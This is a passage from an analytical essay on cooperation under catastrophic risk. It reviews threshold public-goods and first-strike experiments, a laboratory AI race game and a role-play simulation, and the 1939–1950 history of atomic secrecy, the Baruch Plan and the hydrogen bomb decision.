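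The experiment used 40 groups of ten students, and the instructions never mentioned the climate. Each player could contribute up to 20 poker chips, of which ten cost €0.10 each and ten cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group's total fell below a threshold, each player lost €15. Players first proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, neither of which was binding. They then decided once how many chips to contribute.

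In the baseline condition, the threshold was 150 chips. In the other conditions, after the players had paid, a spinning wheel set the loss (between €10 and €20), the threshold (between 100 and 200 chips), or both. The average loss stayed at €15 and the average threshold at 150 chips.

| Threshold | Loss per player | Average group pledge | Average group contribution | Groups that avoided the loss |
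|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the threshold cut contributions in half, even though the players pledged slightly more, while uncertainty about the size of the loss did not hurt cooperation. Of the 20 groups that didn't know the threshold, 16 contributed too little to have any chance of avoiding the loss. The other four reduced the probability of the loss to between 80 and 93 percent, and all four suffered it when the wheel was spun.

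When the threshold was known, 98 percent of players contributed at least what they had pledged, and each of the two failures was caused by one person who gave far less than they had pledged. When it was unknown, most players gave less than they had pledged, and they used their proposals and pledges to encourage others to contribute. Some avoided proposing the 200 chips that would have guaranteed safety because they thought a lower figure would be more credible.

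### Why one player's payment stops being decisive

Suppose everyone else is contributing a fair share, and one player is deciding whether to buy one more €1 chip. The chip returns €0.05 to the buyer in any case. The rest of its value to the buyer is €15 times the reduction it causes in the probability of disaster.

If the threshold is known to be 150 and the group has 149 chips, the next chip removes the whole risk. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip within that range lowers the risk by only one percentage point.

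| Threshold | Reduction in risk from one more chip | Value to the buyer | Value to all ten players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 (the 150th chip) | 100 points | €15.05 | €150.50 |
| 145 to 155 | 10 points | €1.55 | €15.50 |
| 140 to 160 | 5 points | €0.80 | €8.00 |
| 135 to 165 | 3.3 points | €0.55 | €5.50 |
| 100 to 200 | 1 point | €0.20 | €2.00 |

In every row, the chip is worth more than €1 to the group, but in the bottom three it is worth less than €1 to the player who buys it, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. With a range of 100 to 200, a player whose fair share is 20 chips can hold back the ten expensive ones, save €10 and expect to lose only €2. If all ten players do this, the total falls from 200 to 100, disaster is certain, and each player ends up €10 worse off than if all had paid in full.

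Unlike the equally safe players in Tan's race model, each player here can slightly change the probability of disaster, so the size of the loss still matters. When the threshold is uncertain over a range of 100 chips, the group could coordinate on full safety if each player stood to lose at least €95 instead of €15. A larger potential loss can therefore offset uncertainty about the threshold, but it has to grow in proportion to that uncertainty.

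By the same arithmetic, the dividing line between the two games is a range of about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (*Nature Climate Change*, 2014). They added 30 groups, ten for each of the three middle rows of the table, and compared them with groups from the earlier experiment.

With a range of 145 to 155, groups contributed 154 chips on average. Four of the ten eliminated the risk, and the other six each had a 30 to 80 percent chance of avoiding disaster. With a range of 140 to 160, the average fell to 117, and the best group stopped at 139, one chip short of having any chance. Average pledges were about 151 chips per group in both conditions, so nobody could have told from the pledges alone which groups were heading for disaster.

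The theory predicted that players on the wrong side of the line would contribute nothing, but they contributed a good deal, often by buying all ten of the cheap chips and none of the expensive ones. People may also cooperate more when a threshold is uncertain than when there is none, as they did in another experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, cited by Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

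### What this means for treaties

Barrett's theory applies the same reasoning to countries cutting emissions. A known threshold turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game only if the loss from crossing it is large compared with the cost of avoiding it. In his example with 20 countries, avoiding the threshold is worthwhile for the group if each country would lose at least 50 units from crossing it. But a country will do its share out of self-interest only if it would lose about 421 units. If the loss is between those figures, all the countries agree that the disaster is worth preventing, but each still prefers to cheat.

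The gap exists because cutting emissions has benefits besides preventing the catastrophe. A country that abandons the effort still benefits from the slower warming that other countries' cuts bring, which partly offsets its losses from the catastrophe. If the cuts did nothing except prevent the catastrophe, the gap would disappear.

Above 421, a treaty only has to tell each country what to do. All of them will join and comply because cheating would set off the catastrophe. When the threshold is uncertain, that deterrent is usually too weak. Barrett concludes that a catastrophe with an uncertain threshold gives countries more reason to cooperate without making them more likely to do it. He suggests that treaties include their own penalties, such as the trade restrictions in the agreement that protects the ozone layer.

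### Warnings that arrive partway through

Barrett and Dannenberg's players decided only once, whereas governments can watch each other and adjust. Hurlstone and colleagues therefore used Milinski's ten-round format, with 240 people from an Australian university playing in groups of six. Players made proposals and pledges before the first and sixth rounds. If a group missed the threshold, its members lost 90 percent of their remaining money.

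Ten groups knew that the threshold was $120, and another ten knew only that it was between $0 and $240. The remaining 20 groups started with the same range as the second ten, but halfway through they received an unexpected warning that narrowed it to between $84 and $156 for ten groups and between $108 and $132 for the other ten.

| What players knew | Average group contribution | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
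|---|---|---|
| Threshold of $120 | $119 | 90 percent |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42 percent |
| Narrowed to $84 to $156 | $109 | 38 percent |
| Narrowed to $108 to $132 | $124 | 61 percent |

Uncertainty hurt groups less here than in the one-shot game, where groups facing the widest range had almost no chance of avoiding the loss. This is partly because the range here starts at zero, so even a modest contribution lowers the risk, while Barrett and Dannenberg's players got no protection from their first 100 chips. But contributions also fell by only about 15 percent, compared with about half in the one-shot game, so seeing what others pay probably helps too.

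Only the precise warning significantly raised contributions in the second half of the game. The chance of avoiding the loss rose from 42 to 61 percent, but with so few groups, this could be luck. An average of $22 per player would have removed all the risk, but most groups given the precise warning aimed for about $20 each, which left them with roughly even odds. Only two of the ten reached the safe total.

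### Limits of the experiments

Most of the players were students, and none could lose more than a few tens of euros or dollars. Barrett and Dannenberg set aside €20 for each player so that nobody would lose their own money. It is hard to know whether people would behave the same way if they could lose their country or their life.

The players also understood the danger unusually well. The experimenters told everyone the same odds and, in the chip games and the Australian study, checked that they understood them. Nobody had to wonder whether a rival thought the threat was a hoax. That shared understanding makes the failures more discouraging and the successes less encouraging.

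For rival organizations, the most serious omission in these games is a prize for getting ahead. A player who defects saves some money but gains no meaningful advantage over the others. In the chip game with a known threshold of 150, a player who contributes nothing while the others pay their share saves €6 but loses €15.75, and ends up €9.75 worse off. A €10 prize for defecting would give every player a reason to defect, even though all of them knew exactly where the threshold was and what crossing it would cost.

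## Experiments with rivals: first strikes, races and outside threats

Players in the collective-risk games could hurt each other only by holding back money. In a first-strike game, each player can ruin the other, but the only benefit is protection from being ruined. The game reproduces Schelling's story of the householder and the burglar, with students playing for small sums.

### Pressing the button first

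In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) paired strangers, gave each person 1,500 yen and showed each a button for 60 seconds. If neither pressed, both kept their money. The first to press paid 100 yen, and the other player lost 1,000 yen and could no longer press.

Greed can't explain pressing the button, because a striker ends up with 1,400 yen and would have had 1,500 if both had waited. That leaves fear and spite. A frightened player presses to avoid being left with 500 yen, while a spiteful one might press to finish 900 yen ahead. To separate the two motives, the experimenters ran a version in which only one player had a working button and so had nothing to fear. Only one of 26 such players pressed it, compared with about half of players when both could strike.

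Fear that the other player will press can make pressing a sensible choice. If both players are equally likely to be faster when both press, pressing is better for anyone who thinks the other is more than 18 percent likely to press. Below that, waiting is better. The game is therefore a stag hunt in which a little distrust is enough to make pressing the better choice.

Later versions changed how much money players could lose to a strike. In *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi, 2017), 176 Japanese students could lose only half their money. In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016), players could lose four-fifths.

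| Experiment | Starting money | Victim's loss | Players who struck | Chance of attack above which striking pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, first study | 1,500 yen | 1,000 yen | 50 percent | 18 percent |
| 2013, second study | 1,500 yen | 1,000 yen | about 30 percent | 18 percent |
| 2016, one against one | 500 yen | 400 yen | about 40 percent | 40 percent |
| 2017 | 1,000 yen | 500 yen | 19 percent | 33 percent |

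Players struck least often when a strike threatened the smallest share of their money. The 2017 paper suggests that people are readier to strike first when they have more to lose, though the experiments also differed in other ways. Greater danger made players more cooperative in Milinski's game, where paying protected everyone, but in these experiments a player's surest protection was to disable the other player.

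Of the 34 players who struck in the 2017 experiment, 17 said they would have been happier if both had waited, 12 were indifferent, and only five preferred a successful strike. Strikers rated their earlier worry about being struck at 5.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.7 for the others. Players answered after learning the outcome, so some may have been making excuses. The one-button experiment is better evidence because it removed the threat and recorded what people did.

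Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, let players earn money over many rounds and disable each other in any round. A disabled player lost all past earnings and most future ones. They found that players did not strike out of pure nastiness but strongly feared that others would, and up to 80 percent struck. Trust could also build between players.

Organizations decide in groups, and Mifune and colleagues tested whether that affects first strikes, using 399 students. Teams of three, given five minutes to confer, struck other teams about as often as individuals struck individuals. But teams facing a single person struck about twice as often, possibly because they expected the lone player to be frightened and therefore dangerous. In another group experiment, *What Makes People Go to War?*, Böhm, Rusch and Gürerk (2015) found that people attacked preemptively to protect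 their own group. Removing the threat from the other group led to complete peace.

### Arming before striking

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, added an arms race. They paired 228 students in Australia for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12, players earned a few dollars and could spend AU$1 on a "rocket" (the instructions called it a token). In any round, a player could pay AU$1.50 to strike. If one player had more rockets, a strike hurt only the other, who lost all past earnings from the game's main task and 90 percent of future ones. If the players had equal numbers of rockets, a strike by either inflicted these losses on both.

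| Condition | Pairs in which someone struck | Average spending on rockets per player |
|---|---|---|
| Equal start, arsenals visible | 13 of 29 | AU$7.22 |
| Equal start, arsenals hidden | 3 of 29 | AU$7.60 |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead, arsenals visible | 21 of 30 | AU$2.43 |
| The same, with trade | 7 of 26 | AU$3.27 |

When players started equal and could see each other's arsenals, nobody struck while the arsenals were level. In 17 pairs, one player got ahead, and 13 of those pairs ended in a strike, nine of them immediately. When arsenals were hidden, 16 pairs became unequal without knowing it, and none of those players struck. All three strikes in that condition occurred in equally armed pairs and disabled both players. One striker admitted pressing the button by mistake.

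So players who knew, or merely suspected, that a strike would ruin both sides almost never struck, but they kept buying rockets. Average spending was about the same whether or not players could see each other's rockets, and in 12 of the 29 pairs with visible arsenals, both players bought a rocket at every opportunity. The spending was a waste, because two players who trusted each other could have bought nothing and kept the money.

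The condition with a half-rocket head start was the most violent, and spending there was low partly because strikes ended the contest early. Fifteen of the 21 strikes came when the players were half a rocket apart, while most of the peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets. This pattern and the effect of hiding the arsenals both fit the model of Armstrong and colleagues, since players did more harm when they could see that a rival was close.

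Allowing the players to trade cut the proportion of pairs with a strike from 70 to 27 percent, although spending on rockets did not fall. In each round, the two players could divide AU$7 if they agreed on the shares. A strike ended the trading for good, so each player had a financial reason not to strike.

In a related experiment, *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022), one player acted as a declining power that could fight now or face a stronger rival later. Players fought less when the shift in power was smaller and when the rising side could commit itself. Communication and repeated interaction also reduced fighting.

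### An AI race in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) includes a prize for coming first, which none of the strike games has. People recruited online played in pairs, each running a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Two Safe players earned 1 point each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

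From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone farthest then won 100 points, worth £2. If players tied, they split the prize.

A winner could suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race, including the prize. The probability of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the condition. Players who tied faced the same risk, but losers faced none.

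The rules imply the following expected payoffs, in points, for a race of exactly nine rounds.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe, rival always Safe | Unsafe once, rival always Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 109.2 |
| 60 percent | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 103.0 |
| 90 percent | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 99.4 |

When the maximum risk is 10 percent, two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones, so there is little reason for restraint. At 60 and 90 percent, two players do far better if both stay Safe. But a single Unsafe choice is enough to beat a rival who always stays Safe, and it is still very profitable at 90 percent. Raising the maximum risk therefore makes constant recklessness ruinous but removes little of the temptation to get half a step ahead.

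The experiment is based on a mathematical model from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). When the prize is large and Unsafe development is one and a half times as fast as Safe development, the model predicts that players will drift toward Unsafe if the risk is below about 78 percent and toward Safe if it is above. The experiment's 60 and 90 percent conditions fall on either side of that threshold. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered the prediction that people would choose Safe more often at 90 percent than at 60.

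The main analysis covers 338 people from the second round onward. Players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time in both conditions. At that rate, a winner in the 90 percent condition had about an even chance of losing everything. The experimenters then added the 10 percent condition, where players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, a difference that was just barely statistically significant. Players' taste for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices in the race.

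The data did not support the experimenters' main predictions, so they looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players imitated their rivals. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, depending on the statistical model. This effect narrowly missed significance in the type of analysis the experimenters had preregistered.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Trailing players were more inclined to choose Unsafe mainly after a round in which both sides had chosen Safe, and even then the effect was significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). After a player had chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, with players who were ahead more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that these are associations, because each choice depends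 on all of both players' earlier choices.

Most importantly, the loss was private, so the experiment doesn't test how people respond to a shared catastrophe. A winner's setback didn't hurt the loser, and players who stayed behind faced no penalty for being reckless. This may be why some trailing players took risks, whether or not they were afraid of losing. If a setback had ruined both players, even the one behind would have had a reason to want the leader to be careful. Han and colleagues report that their model gives the same results when the setback is shared, but its players are simulated, and real players had already ignored the difference between 60 and 90 percent.

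### Threats from outside

In the strike games, players feared each other. People who hope a catastrophe will unite rivals are usually thinking of an outside danger, such as an asteroid or an epidemic.

Groups tend to cooperate more when they believe something threatens all of their members. Barclay and Benard (2013), in *Who Cries Wolf, and When?*, showed that people exploit this tendency. Players in their group games paid to make a threat look worse to the others, and they paid more when they held a privileged position that they could lose. The exaggeration made the group cooperate more. Alarm can likewise produce restraint among rival organizations, but a rival who knows that leaders have a motive to exaggerate may discount even an honest warning.

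A common enemy doesn't always help, either. De Jaegher and Hoyer (2016), in *By-product mutualism and the ambiguous effects of harsher environments*, modeled two players under attack and found that greater adversity has two opposing effects. A player loses more by deserting a partner who cooperates, but can also gain less by cooperating with one who doesn't. Much as in the stag hunt, the same danger can keep rivals cooperating if they already trust each other and reinforce their distrust if they don't.

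Psychologists have also tested whether thinking about a global danger changes people's attitudes to war. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people cling to their own group and its values, and earlier studies found that such reminders can increase support for violence against enemies. Pyszczynski, Motyl and colleagues reported that this effect could reverse when people also thought about climate change as a danger to all of humanity (*Drawing attention to global climate change decreases support for war*, 2012). This contrast is similar to the distinction between a threat to the nation and a threat to everyone.

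That finding should be treated with caution because it concerns opinions, which people can express without consequence, and because its method has a poor record. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2022) repeated a classic experiment in which death reminders had made Americans favor a writer who praised their country over one who criticized it. Seventeen laboratories tested 1,550 people and could not reproduce the result. They did not test attitudes to war or mention the climate, so the 2012 finding may still be right, but it needs its own replication.

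Experiments in which members of rival nations play each other for money are more informative. Gries had 115 American, 106 Chinese and 99 Japanese students play the preemptive strike game in *How Defensive Aggression Contributes to Great Power Conflict*. Chinese and Japanese players struck each other and Americans more often than they struck compatriots. Players also struck more if they already saw the other country as a competitor. The 2017 study found no such bias between groups of students sorted by their taste in paintings, so the bias probably comes from what people believe about a particular rival.

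Gries then showed 127 American adults real CNN interviews that presented economic ties between the United States and China more positively or more negatively. The positive version reduced strikes against Chinese players but not against Japanese ones. The negative version made viewers angrier about China's rise and increased strikes against Chinese players. The interviews concerned trade, so the experiment didn't test how people would respond to news of a shared catastrophe. But the interviews changed behavior toward a specific rival, which suggests that a warning's effect may depend on what it implies about the other side. A warning that presents the rival as the source of the danger could easily provoke the same reaction as the negative interviews.

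### Playing out an AI race

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game in which teams run governments and AI companies through several years of imagined progress. Unlike the students in the button experiment, the players know that the technology in the game could cause a catastrophe, and they can negotiate, spy, regulate and invest in safety. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 sessions over four years.

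Players who knew the danger still raced, and the races destabilized the imagined world. They also negotiated international agreements, though these were often hard to sustain. Good endings almost always required coordination between teams that had strong incentives to compete.

This is weak evidence about how awareness of the stakes affects rivals. The findings are the impressions of the people who ran the sessions, and there was no comparison group of players who thought the technology was safe. The designers also decided how dangerous racing would be and how much the winner would gain, both of which are in dispute. Players lose nothing real when a game ends in catastrophe, and some may have raced just to see what would happen.

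## The atomic bomb from 1939 to 1950

Physicists faced a real version of this problem in 1939, when they realized that an enormously powerful uranium bomb might be possible. They had to decide whether to share what they knew with each other, which would also mean sharing it with Germany.

### Secrecy about fission

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about an atomic bomb since 1933, when he thought of a nuclear chain reaction. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and some suspected that he wanted to make money from the patent.

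In January 1939, Szilard learned in New York that scientists had discovered fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei by particles called neutrons. If each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction would be possible. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

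On February 2, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris. He said that physicists might need to stop publishing, and that he would send a cable if they agreed to stop. Two days later, Fermi wrote to Joliot that he too was working on fission, but didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

That same month, German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and his friends now campaigned in earnest for secrecy, and won promises of support from physicists in Britain and Washington. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr went along, though he doubted that secrecy would work. To protect their careers, physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them.

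Joliot's group called the plan "very reasonable" but too late, and went on publishing. Hitler alarmed them too, but they thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all, and that nuclear power would come sooner. If they kept quiet and others didn't, they could lose credit for their discoveries and money for their research. They could hardly believe that every laboratory would stick to a pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. A news release had also wrongly reported that a group in Washington had made the French group's discovery first, so the Americans did not seem to be keeping quiet.

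The French therefore refused mainly because they doubted that a bomb was likely soon, that silence would prevent one, and that others would stay silent. How terrible a bomb would be had little to do with their decision. Weart thinks they might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

In April, the French published an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Three German scientists alerted their government, and official research began in both Germany and Britain.

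Secrecy came anyway once the war began. By the summer of 1940, American physicists were censoring their own papers on fission without a government order. Ernest Lawrence, a leading Berkeley physicist, admitted that he would have opposed this six months earlier. The censorship may have mattered a great deal. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor, and he reluctantly kept the result secret at Columbia's request. German scientists measured carbon's absorption incorrectly, gave up on it, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of.

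Szilard wanted to keep the dictatorships from learning about fission while physicists elsewhere went on studying it, so none of this was restraint in building a bomb.

### The race with Germany

In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that Szilard had helped write. It warned that extremely powerful bombs might be possible, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Roosevelt set up a committee, which did very little. The project sped up only after Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, calculated in 1940 that a bomb would need far less uranium than others had assumed, if it was the right kind. By 1942, the United States was building a bomb on an industrial scale in the Manhattan Project.

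Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the project's laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. In a 1985 essay, excerpted as *Rotblat Account*, he recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, said that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, but he stayed because, as he explained in an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, he couldn't be sure the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut.

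The German army concluded in 1942 that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war. In November 1944, the American intelligence mission Alsos captured papers in Strasbourg showing that German physicists were still at an early stage of research. Rotblat heard late that year that the Germans had given up, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

Hardly anyone followed Rotblat in leaving the project. CERN Courier notes that few people at Los Alamos questioned whether to continue, even though many had begun to fear an arms race after the war. The reason his colleagues most often gave him for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, or feared that leaving would damage their careers. Rotblat thought most scientists on the project had no moral scruples about it and were content to let others decide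 how to use their work.

The American fear of a German atomic bomb was reasonable at first. German chemists had discovered fission, and the German government had started research on it before the American government did. In 1941, nobody outside Germany could know that its program would stall. The common lesson that the Americans raced without a serious German rival is true only of the expensive years from 1942 onward.

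In Tan's model, a leader that knows its rival is years behind can be careful. American leaders learned at the end of 1944 that Germany was years behind, but they did not slow down. Fear of Germany had been enough to start the project, but by then there were other reasons to continue. The factories were largely built, the war with Japan was still going on, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union.

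### Plans for international control

Some scientists tried to prevent a nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union before the war had ended. In 1944, Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and negotiate joint control of it. Churchill responded that Bohr was close to committing "mortal crimes". In June 1945, scientists in Chicago warned in the Franck Report that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race and destroy the trust that an agreement would require. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first. Gordon Arneson, an official who worked with the committee advising the government on the bomb, told WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that the committee instead wanted to use the bomb against Japan at the first opportunity.

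After Hiroshima, ideas about international control that would once have seemed naive became official policy. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines what happened to them. In March 1946, a group that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer produced the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, named after the two officials who had commissioned it. The group believed that inspectors alone could not stop countries from cheating, so it proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could help make a bomb. The authority would spread these plants among countries so that nobody would be far ahead if the agreement collapsed and governments seized whatever was on their territory.

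President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations. "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead," Baruch told the delegates on June 14, as Williams (2005) quotes him. But he had changed the proposal in ways that favored the United States. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a very different plan.

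| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous plants | An international authority | An international authority, with more left to private industry | National governments |
| When the US gives up its bombs | In the last stage | In the last stage | Within three months |
| Punishment for cheating | Relies on openness more than punishment | Swift and certain, with no veto | Each country's own laws, and the veto stays |

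Baruch spent much of his effort trying to abolish the great powers' veto in the UN Security Council. His critics pointed out that this hardly mattered, because if a country started building bombs, the others could threaten it with war regardless of the voting rules.

The order of the steps mattered much more. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium, while the United States kept its bombs and went on making more. Henry Wallace, the US secretary of commerce, observed that the Soviets had only two cards, American ignorance of their uranium and of their scientific progress. Under the plan, they would have to show both before the Americans decided whether to continue. If the Americans then quit, they would still have the information and could use a list of Soviet nuclear sites to choose targets.

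According to a history by OSTI, an office of the US Energy Department, Gromyko wanted to consider how to enforce the ban only after it took effect. Under this plan, the Americans would have destroyed the weapons they relied on to offset the Soviet army in Europe, without knowing whether the Soviets were secretly building their own.

Smaller steps would not have removed the difficulty entirely. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspection system could have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet state's survival. In December 1946, the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further.

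### Would Stalin have accepted any plan?

A better offer than Baruch's would probably have failed too. Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. In November 1946 he did approve a proposal for permanent international inspection, according to documents from his files that the historian David Holloway discusses in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (2020). Holloway cautions that this doesn't mean Stalin considered an agreement possible or desirable, since a reasonable-sounding alternative also helped to deny the Americans any political advantage from their atomic monopoly.

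Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons." The first remark describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which Stalin wanted a bomb whatever the Americans did. The second leaves open a stag hunt, in which he wanted one because he expected the Americans to keep theirs. We can't tell from the evidence which it was, because the United States never offered to disarm first.

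Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were more than enough reasons for the Baruch Plan to fail, and that only radically different circumstances could have produced an agreement. One such circumstance they list is leaders being far more worried about an arms race. Stalin did not appear to fear the bomb's destructive effects or a race to build more. Most American policymakers were thinking no more than a decade ahead and expected to stay in front. Groves usually said that the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb, although two senior science officials had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up in four. The people in charge were not very frightened, so the plan's failure is weak evidence of what two frightened rivals would do.

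Fear of a Soviet bomb could also have led the United States to attack first. One audience member recalled the philosopher Bertrand Russell arguing that war was bound to come once both sides had the bomb, so America should attack before the Soviets got one. Several American generals also favored a preventive war. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the government's restraint partly to a war-weary public, a shortage of bombs (it had only 13 at the end of 1947), and overconfidence in the American lead. Better intelligence about the Soviet program might have reduced that overconfidence and helped the advocates of war.

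### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Truman announced the test on September 23, and within weeks some scientists and members of Congress were pressing him to build a hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super". It would use an atomic bomb to set off the fusion of hydrogen, and its builders could make the explosion as large as they wanted by adding more fuel.

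The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to begin an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super. The committee gave the effort a better than even chance of success within five years, but all eight members present opposed it. Six of them wrote that the Super might become "a weapon of genocide" and that nobody should ever produce one. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "an evil thing considered in any light", but proposed first inviting other countries to join a pledge not to build it.

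The committee also answered people who feared that the Soviets would go ahead regardless. It argued that an American program would not deter a Soviet one, and that if the Soviets used a Super, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. By this reasoning, coming second would do the United States little harm, so it could hold back. While urging restraint on the Super, the same report recommended studying how to produce more material for atomic bombs and intensifying work on bombs for the battlefield.

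Fermi and Rabi's pledge had a practical advantage over the Baruch Plan because Americans would not have needed inspectors inside the Soviet Union to discover a Soviet violation. The committee believed that nobody could develop a Super without test explosions, and Fermi and Rabi thought that other countries would very probably detect a test. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is easier to sustain when cheating is discovered quickly. A cheater would still have had a head start in research by the time of its first test, but the American stockpile would have limited the benefit.

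The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who led the armed forces, were sure that the Soviets would build a hydrogen bomb. *H-Bomb, Decision to Build* recounts that they wanted to build it first and feared that the Soviets would exploit any sign of weakness. Some scientists reluctantly agreed. The chemist Harold Urey told Time that he was "very unhappy" to conclude that the United States should build the bomb, but he said that losing the arms race on purpose would mean losing the country's liberties.

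Truman met his three advisers on the hydrogen bomb on January 31, 1950. According to the usual account, he asked whether the Soviets could build one, and they said yes. In the version given by Oxford University Press, he replied, "What the hell are we waiting for?" That version also says that the meeting lasted seven minutes and that he had already made up his mind. He announced that day only that work would continue, but The New York Review of Books reports that he secretly ordered an all-out effort in March.

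This time the United States did have a rival, since Soviet physicists had started work on a hydrogen bomb before Truman's decision. The Joint Chiefs were right about Soviet intentions, but that doesn't show that they were right about what to do. The United States tested its first full-scale device in November 1952, and the Soviets tested a comparable one three years later. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the weapons scientist Herbert York presents the committee's advice as basically correct in hindsight.

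### Which belief drove the racing?

Supporters and opponents of the hydrogen bomb both expected it to be enormously destructive, so the scale of the destruction can't explain their disagreement. In its report to Truman, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the Atomic Energy Commission described the decision as whether to develop a bomb that could obliterate 100 square miles or more. The two sides disagreed about what the Soviets would do and how much it would matter if only the Soviets had such a weapon.

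The timing also points to mistrust of the Soviets. American physicists had been studying the hydrogen bomb since the war, but the government made it a priority only after the Soviet atomic test. The test showed that the Soviets could build advanced weapons much sooner than most officials had expected, but it revealed nothing new about how many people a hydrogen bomb could kill.

The advantage of having the bomb mattered more when there was no nuclear rival to fear. In 1945, some American officials, including Secretary of State James Byrnes, hoped that their monopoly would help them get their way in negotiations. Byrnes came around to international control after he realized that the bomb was not making the Soviets more cooperative. The bomb was as destructive as before, but the advantage of keeping control of it looked smaller to him.

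People who raced mostly feared that an enemy would have the bomb. Szilard trusted his own side with it far more than he trusted Germany. His attitude was close to the saviour premium, except that the loss he feared would fall mainly on Germany's enemies. Those who feared a loss for all of humanity, such as Bohr and the members of the General Advisory Committee, usually recommended restraint, as the restraint prediction implies. But they were advisers, while Truman would have taken the blame if the Soviets had gotten ahead, so their different jobs may explain their positions as much as their different fears do.

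Even they held back only while doing so could still make a difference. By the summer of 1950, the government was going to build the weapon Fermi had called evil whether or not he helped, and he went to Los Alamos that summer and worked on it.

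## Nuclear arms control after the Cuban missile crisis

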